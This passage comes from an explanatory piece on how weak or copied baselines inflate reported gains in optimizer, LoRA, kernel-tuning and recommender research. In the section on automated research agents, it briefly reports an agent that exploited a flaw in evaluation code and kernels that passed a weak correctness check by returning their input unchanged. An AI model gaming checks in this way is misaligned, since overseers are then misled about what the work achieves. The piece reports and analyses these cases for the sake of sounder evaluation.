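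In one maths comparison, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with the default prompt and had a reference score of 19.3% after tuning. The naive report was 21.4%, which is above the default score, while the reference score is below it, so the researchers counted the naive verdict as wrong. But the hard-choice score was 21.1%, which suggests that the best prompt did beat the default.

### Agents that make hundreds of attempts

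Automated research makes unequal budgets routine. An agent changes a program, measures the result and keeps the change if the score improves. It may do this hundreds of times, while the original program stays fixed as the baseline. The final gain depends on both the agent's work and the quality of the original program.

In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), an agent tuned a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. The agent's best version was 10.6 times faster than a naive first draft, but 2.03 times faster than the fair baseline the search had started from. Speed-ups are ratios, so a slower baseline multiplies the reported gain. The naive draft was about 5.2 times slower than the fair baseline, and 5.2 × 2.03 is about 10.6.

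Chen groups this with the case of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer, an agent that also wrote GPU programs. Its claimed speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 after a correction, but the cause was different. The agent had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which a better baseline would not have exposed. In Chen's own experiments, two programs appeared to be 61,000 times faster because they returned their input unchanged. They passed the correctness check because the task was to replace negative numbers with zero and the test inputs were all positive.

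To test how much of a gain any search would have found, Chen replaced the language model with random changes to the program. On one kernel task, the language model produced 11 to 14 usable attempts out of 20 and random search produced three, but both reached the same limit, with best times of 2.48 and 2.47 milliseconds. Strong baselines can also leave little to gain. On a standard set of 100 kernel tasks, the agent produced correct programs for 51%, and their median speed-up over the widely used library PyTorch was 1.0001.

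In *RankEvolve*, Nian, Park and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent rewrite a BM25 program over 300 steps to improve a score weighted 80% recall@100 and 20% nDCG@10, averaged over 12 datasets. They kept 16 other datasets for the final test.

The starting point was untuned BM25, with Pyserini's defaults of k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4, and the main results table includes no tuned BM25. A separate experiment comes close to supplying one. In its "constrained" version, the agent could only change BM25's parameters and choose among standard variants of its components, while in the "freeform" version it could rewrite the whole method.

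| Program | Score on the 12 search datasets | Score on the 16 held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting BM25 | 40.30 | 49.77 |
| Constrained, 200 steps | 42.87 | 50.47 |
| Freeform, 200 steps | 44.35 | 51.20 |
| Freeform, 300 steps | 44.58 | 52.22 |

On the 12 search datasets, the constrained version achieved 2.57 of the 4.28 points gained, or 60%. On the held-out datasets, it achieved 0.70 of 2.45 points, or 29%. The final program's lead over the constrained version was almost the same on both groups of datasets, at 1.71 and 1.75 points. The benefit of the new parts of the formula therefore carried over to other datasets, while most of the benefit of tuning did not.

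Nian and colleagues concluded that tuning alone has limited potential. Their experiment is a weak test of that, because the search had to find one set of values for 12 very different datasets. Sweeping k1 and b separately for each collection might raise the baseline further. The search budgets also differed. With 200 steps each, the freeform version led by only 0.73 points on the held-out datasets, although the constrained search had found its best program by step 115 and might not have improved with more steps. The final program was also about 11 times slower per query than BM25.

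That result was measured on held-out datasets, so selection luck did not affect it. A similar experiment, which Turnbull described on his blog, softwaredoug, in 2026, had less protection against such luck. His agent edited a BM25 program over eight rounds, using a small sample of MS MARCO. It could inspect the training queries in detail but received only a pass-or-fail result for each change on separate validation queries.

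The score on the sample rose steadily, but the score on the full collection stopped improving after the first round, apart from a tiny rise near the end. Turnbull found a likely reason in the agent's list of words to ignore. Besides "the" and "is", it included the stems of "medicine" and "vacation", which seemed to help only on the small sample. The agent never saw the validation queries, but it fitted the program to them by repeatedly keeping whatever passed the check.

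## Why giving every method the same settings is not fair

Many researchers run all their methods at the same learning rate and other settings, and treat this as a controlled comparison. But each method has its own best settings, so shared settings can suit one method and leave another scoring far below its best. Suppose two methods can both score 75, the first at a learning rate of 0.001 and the second at 0.0001. If both run at 0.0001, the first might score only 70, and the second would seem five points better. In the identity for the reported gain, this is 5 = 0 + 5 − 0. If both run at 0.001, the first could seem better by just as much.

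Shared settings may also favour the new method more often than the baseline, because researchers usually choose them while developing the new method. Sharing settings was common in both pretraining and fine-tuning language models, and researchers have now run large sweeps in both areas.

### Similar optimizers with different needs

An optimizer is the algorithm that updates a network's weights during training. For each weight it uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss, or prediction error, changes with that weight. Most developers of language models use AdamW, a version of Adam that also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, gives a simplified step as

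**new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × m/(√v + ε)**

where η is the learning rate, λ is the amount of weight decay, m is a running average of the weight's gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant.

Lion, an optimizer similar to AdamW that needs less memory, replaces the fraction in AdamW's update with +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the averaged gradient. Despite their similarity, the two work best with different settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) swept both and found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

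A rough calculation accounts for much of this difference. AdamW's fraction is usually well below 1, because noisy gradients partly cancel in m but their squares cannot cancel in v. If the gradients were pure noise and m kept 90% of its old value at each step, a common choice, the fraction would typically be about √(0.1/1.9) = 0.23. At the same learning rate, Lion's steps would then be about four times as large as AdamW's, so Lion needs a learning rate about four times smaller. Each step also shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, so keeping that product the same requires a λ about four times larger, or roughly 0.4. Running both optimizers at the best settings for one would therefore put the other at a disadvantage.

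### Sweeping eleven optimizers one setting at a time

Many recent papers claim that their optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of them took AdamW's settings from the recipe that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

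Their full study, first released in 2025 and revised in October 2026, compares AdamW with ten alternatives. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The main score was the loss on held-out web text at the end of training.

For each optimizer, the sweep worked as follows:

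1. Start from settings close to those in the paper that proposed the optimizer.
2. Pick one hyperparameter and try every value on its grid, with all the others fixed.
3. Accept the best new value only if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Repeat for the other hyperparameters, and keep making passes until no change meets the threshold.

For AdamW, the grid covered the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and five other settings. In one example, AdamW's starting settings gave a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lowered the loss to 3.282. Halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263.

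Changing one setting at a time takes far fewer runs than trying every combination, but it can stop before finding the best settings. If a higher learning rate helps only with lower weight decay, changing either one alone makes the loss worse, and the sweep will keep both old values. Wen and colleagues therefore claim only that no single change would improve the settings they found.

They ran this full sweep for six combinations of model size and data, and for another six they swept only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters, they mostly relied on a formula fitted to the smaller models, which predicted the best settings from model size and amount of data. To check the formula, they ran a full sweep for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and the smallest amount of data, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They report no such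 check for the other optimizers at that size, so the new methods could be under-tuned in the results for the largest models.

### Measuring a speedup

To turn losses into speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size, with the loss falling towards a floor as the amount of data D grows. They then read off how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss:

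**speedup = data AdamW needs to reach the loss / data the other optimizer used**

If an optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

This measure turns small differences in loss into large ratios, because the curve is nearly flat by the end of training. On an invented curve where AdamW's loss is 2.5 + D^−0.3, with D in billions of tokens, the loss is 3.00 at 10 billion tokens and 2.91 at 20 billion. An optimizer that reaches 2.91 with only 10 billion tokens has a speedup of 2, although its loss is just 3% lower. On the same curve, lowering the loss by 0.035, as the two changes did in the AdamW example, gives a speedup of about 1.3, so a modestly under-tuned baseline can lead to an impressive reported speedup.

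The ratio also measures data rather than time. Some of the newer optimizers need more computation per step, but Wen and colleagues left this out of the ratio because earlier work had kept the extra computation below 10%.

### The speedups that remained

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The largest speedups came with the smallest model, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best optimizers were about 1.1 times as fast. Their lower loss at that size no longer led to better results on ten standard benchmarks. With the largest amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15% on the benchmarks and Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 66.98%.

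The remaining advantage was consistent, though, and belonged mainly to matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon, Soap and Kron. These treat a layer's weights as a matrix, whereas AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately. An update to a matrix is a sum of directions, each with its own strength, and a few strong directions often dominate. Muon makes all the strengths about equal, so the weak directions also get a full-sized step. On models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while the others averaged less than 1.2 times.

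Poor settings could easily hide this advantage. When Wen and colleagues ran Soap at twice its best learning rate, it lost much of its lead over Mars, an optimizer that works on individual weights. The ranking also depended on when in training they compared the optimizers. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss by different amounts for different optimizers, so the loss curves can cross more than once. Unusual weight decay could also make the loss fall quickly at first and then level off too high. Comparing two optimizers halfway through training can therefore give the wrong winner even if both have good settings. The ranking changed with the amount of data too. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

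Two of the original papers did tune AdamW. The Soap paper tuned the baseline independently, and its claimed 1.4-fold speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its claimed twofold speedup almost disappeared in the new tests. Wen and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the program that supplied the training text. It did not fully shuffle the text, so the tuning led to a much lower learning rate than would be best with properly shuffled text.

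### A rival benchmark with a different winner

At about the same time, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similarly ambitious comparison in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, training about 2,900 models. They also found that several optimizers could beat a tuned AdamW, but they ranked them differently.

| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
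| Model sizes | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million |
| Tokens per batch | at least 0.4 million | 0.016 to 2 million |
| Peak learning rate, larger experiments | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Leading optimizers | Muon, Soap, Kron | AdEMAMix, Mars |

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars both reduce noise by averaging gradients, so small batches should suit them. The results of Semenov and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. In their experiments, Mars did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. At 720 million parameters, with batches of a million tokens, AdEMAMix and Mars were still clearly ahead.

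The second explanation, learning rates, has better support. Semenov and colleagues tuned each optimizer on fairly short runs and mostly kept the same settings for longer ones. To check this shortcut, they swept five learning rates on a run eight times as long. Soap and D-Muon, a version of Muon with weight decay on all its weights, both did best at the highest rate tested, 0.002. The best rates Wen and colleagues found were two to four times that value. Semenov and colleagues therefore probably under-tuned the matrix-based optimizers, although nobody has shown that higher rates would have put these optimizers first. Wen and colleagues didn't test AdEMAMix, so their study doesn't show where it would rank.

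Semenov and colleagues also examined settings that researchers tend to treat as background. Soap's developers had used a popular codebase that lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak, applied little weight decay and added an extra term to the loss. Semenov and colleagues lowered the rate to 1%, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and dropped the extra term. On a model with 583 million parameters, AdamW then beat Soap. Although Soap's developers had tuned AdamW, their result depended on settings that both methods shared.

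### Larger models and the shrinking speedup

A new optimizer's speedup could shrink as models grow because the optimizer helps less at scale or because its settings get steadily worse. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data. The falling speedup behind that prediction could have either cause.

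*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) supports this second explanation. It derives rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider and deeper. With those rules, matrix-based optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup quickly vanished when the rules were incorrect.

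*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original benchmark, changed the optimizers themselves. It proposed Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update instead of controlling the size indirectly through weight decay. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Both 8-billion runs used hand-chosen settings, so the result doesn't measure the gain over a swept baseline.

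The paper also cites a public speed contest in which AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a target loss and Muon took 3,325, a ratio of 1.7. This is well above the 1.4 limit from the earlier sweep, but the paper labels the Muon entry "tuned" and describes the AdamW entry only as a single run.

The largest test comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for any one token, on one to three trillion tokens. Sweeping each optimizer at that scale would be extremely expensive. The researchers instead multiplied Muon's updates by a constant so that their typical size matched AdamW's, then used the same learning rate for both. This corrects the kind of mismatch in update size found between Lion and AdamW, but it still assumes that Muon and AdamW work best with steps of the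 same size.

Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. With equal batch sizes at 30 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro and 82.5% on maths, compared with 54.5% and 79.7% for the one trained with AdamW. Both scored 62.2% on coding. Results were less consistent at 72 billion parameters, where Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's. The Muon model scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on maths.

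Khona and colleagues found a bigger difference with very large batches, where AdamW got worse but Muon and SOAP did not. Larger batches are useful because they let developers spread training over more chips. Insufficient tuning may explain part of AdamW's decline, since the researchers used a standard square-root rule to adjust the learning rate for batch size and didn't retune it. These experiments differ too much from the earlier ones to test the prediction for 7 billion parameters directly, but they show no sign that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers disappears at that size.

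Tuning two optimizers equally doesn't show which one trains a model in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for AdamW and Muon on small language and image models. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both trained on the same amount of data. When both had the same training time instead, AdamW did 3 to 7% better than Muon on the language models, because the standard Muon program spent more than half its time computing updates. These language models had at most 34 million parameters and ran on one GPU, and the paper cites work on an 8-billion-parameter model where Muon's time penalty was much smaller.

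It is also unclear whether Muon's advantage lasts through fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning, and that larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) instead reports higher scores for models pretrained with Muon. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, they scored 30.8% or 33.8% on the maths test GSM8K, depending on the fine-tuning optimizer, compared with 27.8% or 26.4% for models pretrained with AdamW.

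### LoRA and its nine variants

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes this cheaper by freezing the original weights and training only two small matrices alongside each large one. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA changes its output to

**Wx + (α/r) × BAx**

where A and B are the small matrices, the rank r sets their size, and α is a scaling constant. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 16.8 million weights, A and B at rank 8 have only 65,536 between them. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged.

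Some variants of LoRA start A and B from different values, such as PiSSA, which takes them from the strongest directions of W. Others, such as DoRA, change the formula. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined how 64 papers on such variants had chosen their settings. Of these, 46 had used a fixed learning rate, and only one had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

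They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA on four models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They tried up to 16 learning rates, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table shows part of one sweep, for Google's Gemma-3-1B on maths problems at rank 128 and batch size 64. Each accuracy is an average over three runs.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | 4.55 |
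| 0.000063 | 13.23% | 18.11% | 4.88 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | 3.14 |
| 0.00036 | 19.73% | 20.59% | 0.86 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |

A paper that compared PiSSA with the baseline at a single learning rate would report that PiSSA improves accuracy by half if the rate were 0.00002, and that it is clearly worse if the rate were 0.0011. When each method uses its own best rate, their accuracies differ by 0.22 points, which is less than the run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.8 at those rates.

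The learning rate also mattered far more than the batch size. PiSSA reached 16.1% with the best batch size when the learning rate was fixed at 0.00002, but about 20.6% at any of the three batch sizes when the learning rate was tuned.

Other models and tasks gave similar results. Lee and colleagues ran all nine variants on maths with Qwen3-0.6B, and the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 points apart. Chance could produce that spread. If each run varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the three-run averages of ten identical methods would typically span about 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues also ran four of the variants on the larger Llama-2 models. The gaps were 0.43 points on maths and 1.75 on coding with the 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.81 on maths with the 13-billion-parameter model.

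Small differences may remain at particular ranks. In the Gemma-3-1B maths tests, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 or less and led by 0.33 at rank 256. DoRA led by 1.1 points at rank 8. Lee and colleagues name a variant outside their nine, LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%. The evidence is therefore against most of the claimed improvements, but it doesn't show that plain LoRA can't be beaten.

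### Why the best learning rate depends on curvature

To see why PiSSA needs a lower learning rate, take a model with a single weight whose loss is ½cx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and c is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is cx, so a step with learning rate η changes the distance from x to

**x − ηcx = (1 − ηc)x**

If the learning rate η equals 1/c, where c is the curvature, one step reaches the best value exactly. If η is much smaller, each step reduces the distance to the best value only slightly. If η is greater than 2/c, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows, and training diverges. With c = 1, a learning rate of 0.25 removes a quarter of the distance at each step. With c = 10, the same rate multiplies the distance by −1.5, so each step lands on the other side of the best value and 1.5 times as far away. When the curvature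 is ten times higher, the learning rate must be ten times lower to reduce the distance by the same fraction.

A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and the sharpest one limits the learning rate. Mathematically, this curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Lee and colleagues estimated it at the start of training for one type of weight matrix in Qwen3-0.6B, for the five variants that change LoRA's starting values:

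| Variant | Curvature relative to plain LoRA | Best learning rate relative to plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA, LoRA-GA | up to 100 times | 18 times lower |

The starting values explain why the curvature differs. A change to either matrix, A or B, affects the output in proportion to the other. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so changes to A have no effect at first. PiSSA starts both matrices well away from zero, so the same small change to either one moves the output further than in plain LoRA.

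Curvature predicts the direction of the shift better than its size. A hundredfold increase in curvature should have lowered the best learning rate a hundredfold, but the rate fell only 18-fold. The theory assumes plain gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss, and curvature was measured only at the start of training. The theory also doesn't fit the results for Llama-2-7B at a high learning rate of 0.0011. PiSSA still scored 27.8% on maths and 26.9% on coding, while each of the other methods fell to almost zero on at least one of the two tasks. Because PiSSA started with higher curvature, it should have been among the first to diverge.

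### An eleven-point lead that disappeared

An independent group, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), reached the same conclusion with more variants in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They tested 20 in over 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks. For maths, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and tested it on GSM8K.

At the lowest learning rate, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. LoRA-GA sets its starting matrices so that its first update approximates that of full fine-tuning, and its initial gradients are about 100 times as large as plain LoRA's. At such a low rate, plain LoRA had barely begun to learn when training ended.

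Plain LoRA rose to 75.51% at a learning rate of 0.0001. The highest score by any variant at any rate was 75.59%, from LoRA+, and its lead of 0.08 points amounts to one of the 1,319 test questions. LoRA-GA never exceeded that score, so its lead over plain LoRA fell from 11.24 points to at most 0.08. At the lowest rate, plain LoRA scored at least 22.69 points below its best, a gap about twice the gain that a paper using that rate would have reported.

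On HumanEval, a coding test, only two of the 20 variants beat plain LoRA, and only slightly. He et al. used one random seed throughout, so the small differences they found are weak evidence of which method is best. But the loss of an 11-point lead is too large a change for the seed to explain, and it is consistent with the results of Lee et al.'s sweeps on other models.

### Working well across more settings

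A defender of LoRA-GA could fairly argue that a method that does well even at poor settings is better for people who don't tune, and that comparing only the methods' best scores hides this advantage. He and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they raised the batch size to 256, which leaves fewer updates for the same data, plain LoRA fell from 72.71% to 65.28%, while LoRA-GA's score held up.

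But a comparison at one setting can't show that a method works across many, because the method may just work at different settings from the baseline. In the Gemma-3-1B table, PiSSA leads at low learning rates and trails at high ones, so someone who saw only the low rates would think it was robust. A better test is to count the learning rates at which each method gets close to the best score. Lee and colleagues marked every result of at least 18.5%, about 90% of the maximum. At batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128, plain LoRA reached this level at two, three and three learning rates, and PiSSA at three, four and four. PiSSA's range was one grid step wider, a factor of about 1.8 in the learning rate. This advantage is real but modest, and much smaller than PiSSA's five-point lead at a low rate suggests.

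A method can also be robust to one setting and fragile to another. LoRA-GA performed well with large batches and low learning rates, but when He and colleagues added dropout, its accuracy fell from 72.02% to 51.33%, while that of most other methods hardly changed.

Akhtar and colleagues measured how easy each optimizer is to tune. They drew settings at random from each optimizer's 23 candidates and calculated how much worse, on average, the best setting drawn was than the best of all 23.

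| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% worse | 13.66% worse |
| 5 | 0.42% worse | 1.69% worse |
| 10 | 0.09% worse | 0.67% worse |

Here the baseline was easier to tune, although both optimizers came within 2% of their best results with five settings each. The figures depend on which candidate settings the researchers included, since a list with more bad settings for Muon would make it look more sensitive.

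Robustness to the learning rate matters most when a model is too large for a sweep. Training a very large language model eight times to find its learning rate is impractical, so developers carry the rate over from smaller models. Wen, Dang and colleagues varied the depth of small models and swept the learning rate at every size. The best rate shifted by a factor of three for AdamW and four for Muon, but only about 1.4 with Hyperball. This stability could save a large run from a bad learning rate. LoRA users need this protection much less. In a timing test by He and colleagues, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with plain LoRA took 4 hours and 42 minutes on one GPU, so trying all eight learning rates at that speed would take about a day and a half.

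## Old scores and library defaults carried from paper to paper

Researchers who lack the resources for a hyperparameter sweep often copy a baseline's score or settings from an earlier paper. One group's poor choice of settings can then distort comparisons for years.

Suppose a baseline could reach 75 on a benchmark, but the first group to run it there uses the default settings and gets 70. The group's new method scores 72. Two more groups then copy the published scores into their own tables instead of rerunning the methods.

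| Paper | Baseline | New method | Gain over previous best | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 (run at defaults) | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 70 (copied) | 74 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 70 (copied) | 76 | 2 | 6 |

The first two methods are worse than the baseline at its best, and the third is better by only one point, even though each paper beats the previous record by two points and a chart of the results would show steady progress. If the third method is fully tuned, the identity for the reported gain gives 6 = 1 + 5 − 0. Every gain in the last column includes the baseline's five-point shortfall, because nobody reran the baseline.

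In the search papers that Armstrong and colleagues surveyed, each group started from a basic search engine, and final scores stayed flat over the years. Here the final scores rise, so a plot of results by year doesn't reveal the problem.

Copying the settings instead of the score can be worse. Settings that worked well on one dataset may work poorly on the next, so the baseline's shortfall can grow each time they are copied. A group may also drop the old baseline and compare its method only with recent methods that beat the baseline's score of 70. The low score then no longer appears in the table, but it still determines which methods count as strong.

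Copying a published score can be reasonable. If the data, split and measure are the same, a score published by a method's inventors may be better than any a newcomer would get by rerunning the method, because the inventors had every reason to tune it. Copying is risky when the score was produced by the method's rivals.

### Matrix factorisation on MovieLens

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, examined five years of papers on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. The task is to predict a randomly chosen tenth of the ratings from the rest. The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Lower scores are better.

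One of the baselines was matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every film a list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together, entry by entry, and adding up the results. People who run it must choose the length of the lists and, in the usual version, a learning rate and a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Papers on newer methods had reported large improvements over it. Rendle and colleagues ran it again:

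| Method | Published error | Error when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorisation, Bayesian | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA (2017), the best newer method | 0.7634 | – |

The published errors for matrix factorisation came from papers proposing other methods, while MRMA's came from its own inventors.

The first row has two published errors because the literature listed essentially the same method under two names, RSVD and Biased MF. Their errors should have been almost equal, but they differed by 0.0226. That difference is larger than the apparent progress between 2013 and 2017, when the best error among the new methods fell by 0.0181, from 0.7815 to 0.7634.

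Rendle and colleagues lowered the gradient-descent error with a sweep of only eight settings, combining four penalty values with two learning rates, which they compared on 5% of the training data. They knew which ranges to search from successful entries in the Netflix Prize, a film-rating contest that ended in 2009. Lengthening the lists from 64 to 512 numbers also lowered the error, but only slightly, from 0.7756 to 0.7720. The best learning rate was the higher of the two they tried, so a wider grid might have lowered the error further.

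Bayesian matrix factorisation beat MRMA by 0.0001, which is effectively a tie. Rendle and colleagues then added information that had helped in the Netflix Prize, such as the date of each rating and which films each user had rated, and the error fell to 0.7485. This second improvement is weaker evidence about tuning because it came from extra inputs. Those inputs included which films a user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings themselves. Leaving out the test-set information made the results slightly worse.

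They also acknowledge that the newer methods might improve with more careful tuning. Their results therefore show only that the published comparisons gave no good reason to think these methods were better than matrix factorisation, not that they are worse.

The original papers took the usual precautions of using public data and searching over hyperparameters, and many also reported standard deviations. But a small standard deviation doesn't show that a method was well tuned. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, whose published error of 0.8197 was too high by about 140 times that amount.

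Netflix Prize contestants got much better baseline scores from the same method, matrix factorisation, because the contest rewarded a low error however they achieved it. They kept rerunning the method and publishing improvements. The error of plain matrix factorisation on the contest's public test ratings fell from 0.9094 in one early paper to 0.8985 in a later one. That drop was larger than the 0.0096 by which the contest's leading error fell in a whole year. Academic researchers have little incentive to do the same, because a better score for an old method is hard to publish.

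### Neural recommenders against tuned neighbours

Most recommender systems choose a short list of items for each user and don't need to predict ratings. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers from four leading conferences that proposed neural methods for this task. They could reproduce seven, and reran each with the original paper's data, measures and best settings. They also tried 35 settings for each of several simple baselines and added these to the comparison. Six of the seven methods often lost to the baselines.

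*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the earlier study, covered 26 papers, and the researchers could run the neural methods from 12 of them. Simple methods, now with 50 settings tried for each, beat 11 of the 12. Long-known approaches such as nearest neighbours were enough to beat eight. The other three lost only when the researchers added older machine-learning methods, such as linear models and matrix factorisation, to the comparison.

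A simple baseline can have settings that matter a great deal. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those a user already likes, and it treats two items as similar if the same people used both. For data that record only whether someone used an item, a common form of the similarity is

**people who used both / (√(users of the first × users of the second) + h)**

where h, the shrink term, lowers the similarity of items with few users. Take two obscure films that each have one viewer, the same person, and two popular films that each have 100 viewers, 80 of them shared. With h = 0, the obscure pair scores 1 and the popular pair 0.8, so a single coincidence outranks strong evidence. With h = 10, the obscure pair scores 0.09 and the popular pair 0.73.

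The paper introducing CMN, a neural recommender, compared it with a version of ItemKNN that had no shrink term. The paper on NeuMF, another neural recommender, varied only ItemKNN's number of neighbours. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also tried shrink terms up to 1,000 and several ways of weighting the data, including one from BM25. They didn't measure how much each setting contributed.

The table gives some of their nDCG scores, measured over the top 100 items for Mult-VAE and the top ten for the others. The simple methods are nearest neighbours and random walks between users and items. They ran SLIM, a linear model from 2011, on only some datasets.

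| Neural method | Dataset | Neural score | Best simple method | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a (research papers) | 0.694 | 0.735 | – |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K | 0.236 | 0.260 | – |
| NeuMF | Pinterest | 0.554 | 0.565 | – |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.447 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix | 0.376 | 0.325 | 0.375 |

Mult-VAE did best of the methods tested. It clearly beat all the simple baselines. It tied with SLIM on nDCG but had slightly higher recall. On Netflix, its recall@50 was 0.414, compared with 0.400 for SLIM.

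NeuMF, published in 2017, soon became a standard baseline for later neural recommenders, although tuned older methods beat it on both of its original datasets. The MCRec paper compared its method with NeuMF but took NeuMF's settings from the original paper, whose authors had chosen them for other data.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues confirmed that one neural method, CVAE (2017), was always better than an earlier one, CDL (2015), but a simpler method outperformed both. On one version of CiteULike-a, recall@50 was 0.054 with CDL and 0.077 with CVAE. A nearest-neighbour method that also used the items' content reached 0.184 in the CVAE experiment. Readers who saw only the neural results would correctly conclude that the field was advancing, but they wouldn't know that a simpler method did much better.

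Some of the copying happens because hyperparameter sweeps take a long time. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues needed four hours to train NeuMF once on MovieLens 1M, so trying 50 settings at that speed would take more than eight days. EASE, a linear model from 2019 with a single hyperparameter, was more accurate and took 12 seconds to train. Trying 50 settings would take ten minutes, so computing time is a poor excuse for leaving a baseline like that untuned.

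Several of the papers had faults besides weak tuning. Some had used the test data to choose the number of training passes, and one had used a test set that didn't look like a random sample of the ratings. The 11 losses therefore can't all be put down to under-tuning alone. The researchers also didn't re-tune the neural methods, except for one with a data problem. This is reasonable, since the original papers had reported their best settings for the same data, but some methods might have performed better with more tuning.

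When the researchers wrote to those whose papers on neural methods they couldn't reproduce, 10 of 14 didn't reply. NeuRec's developers did help, but nobody could work out why the method's published results couldn't be reproduced.

### Making any of seven models win

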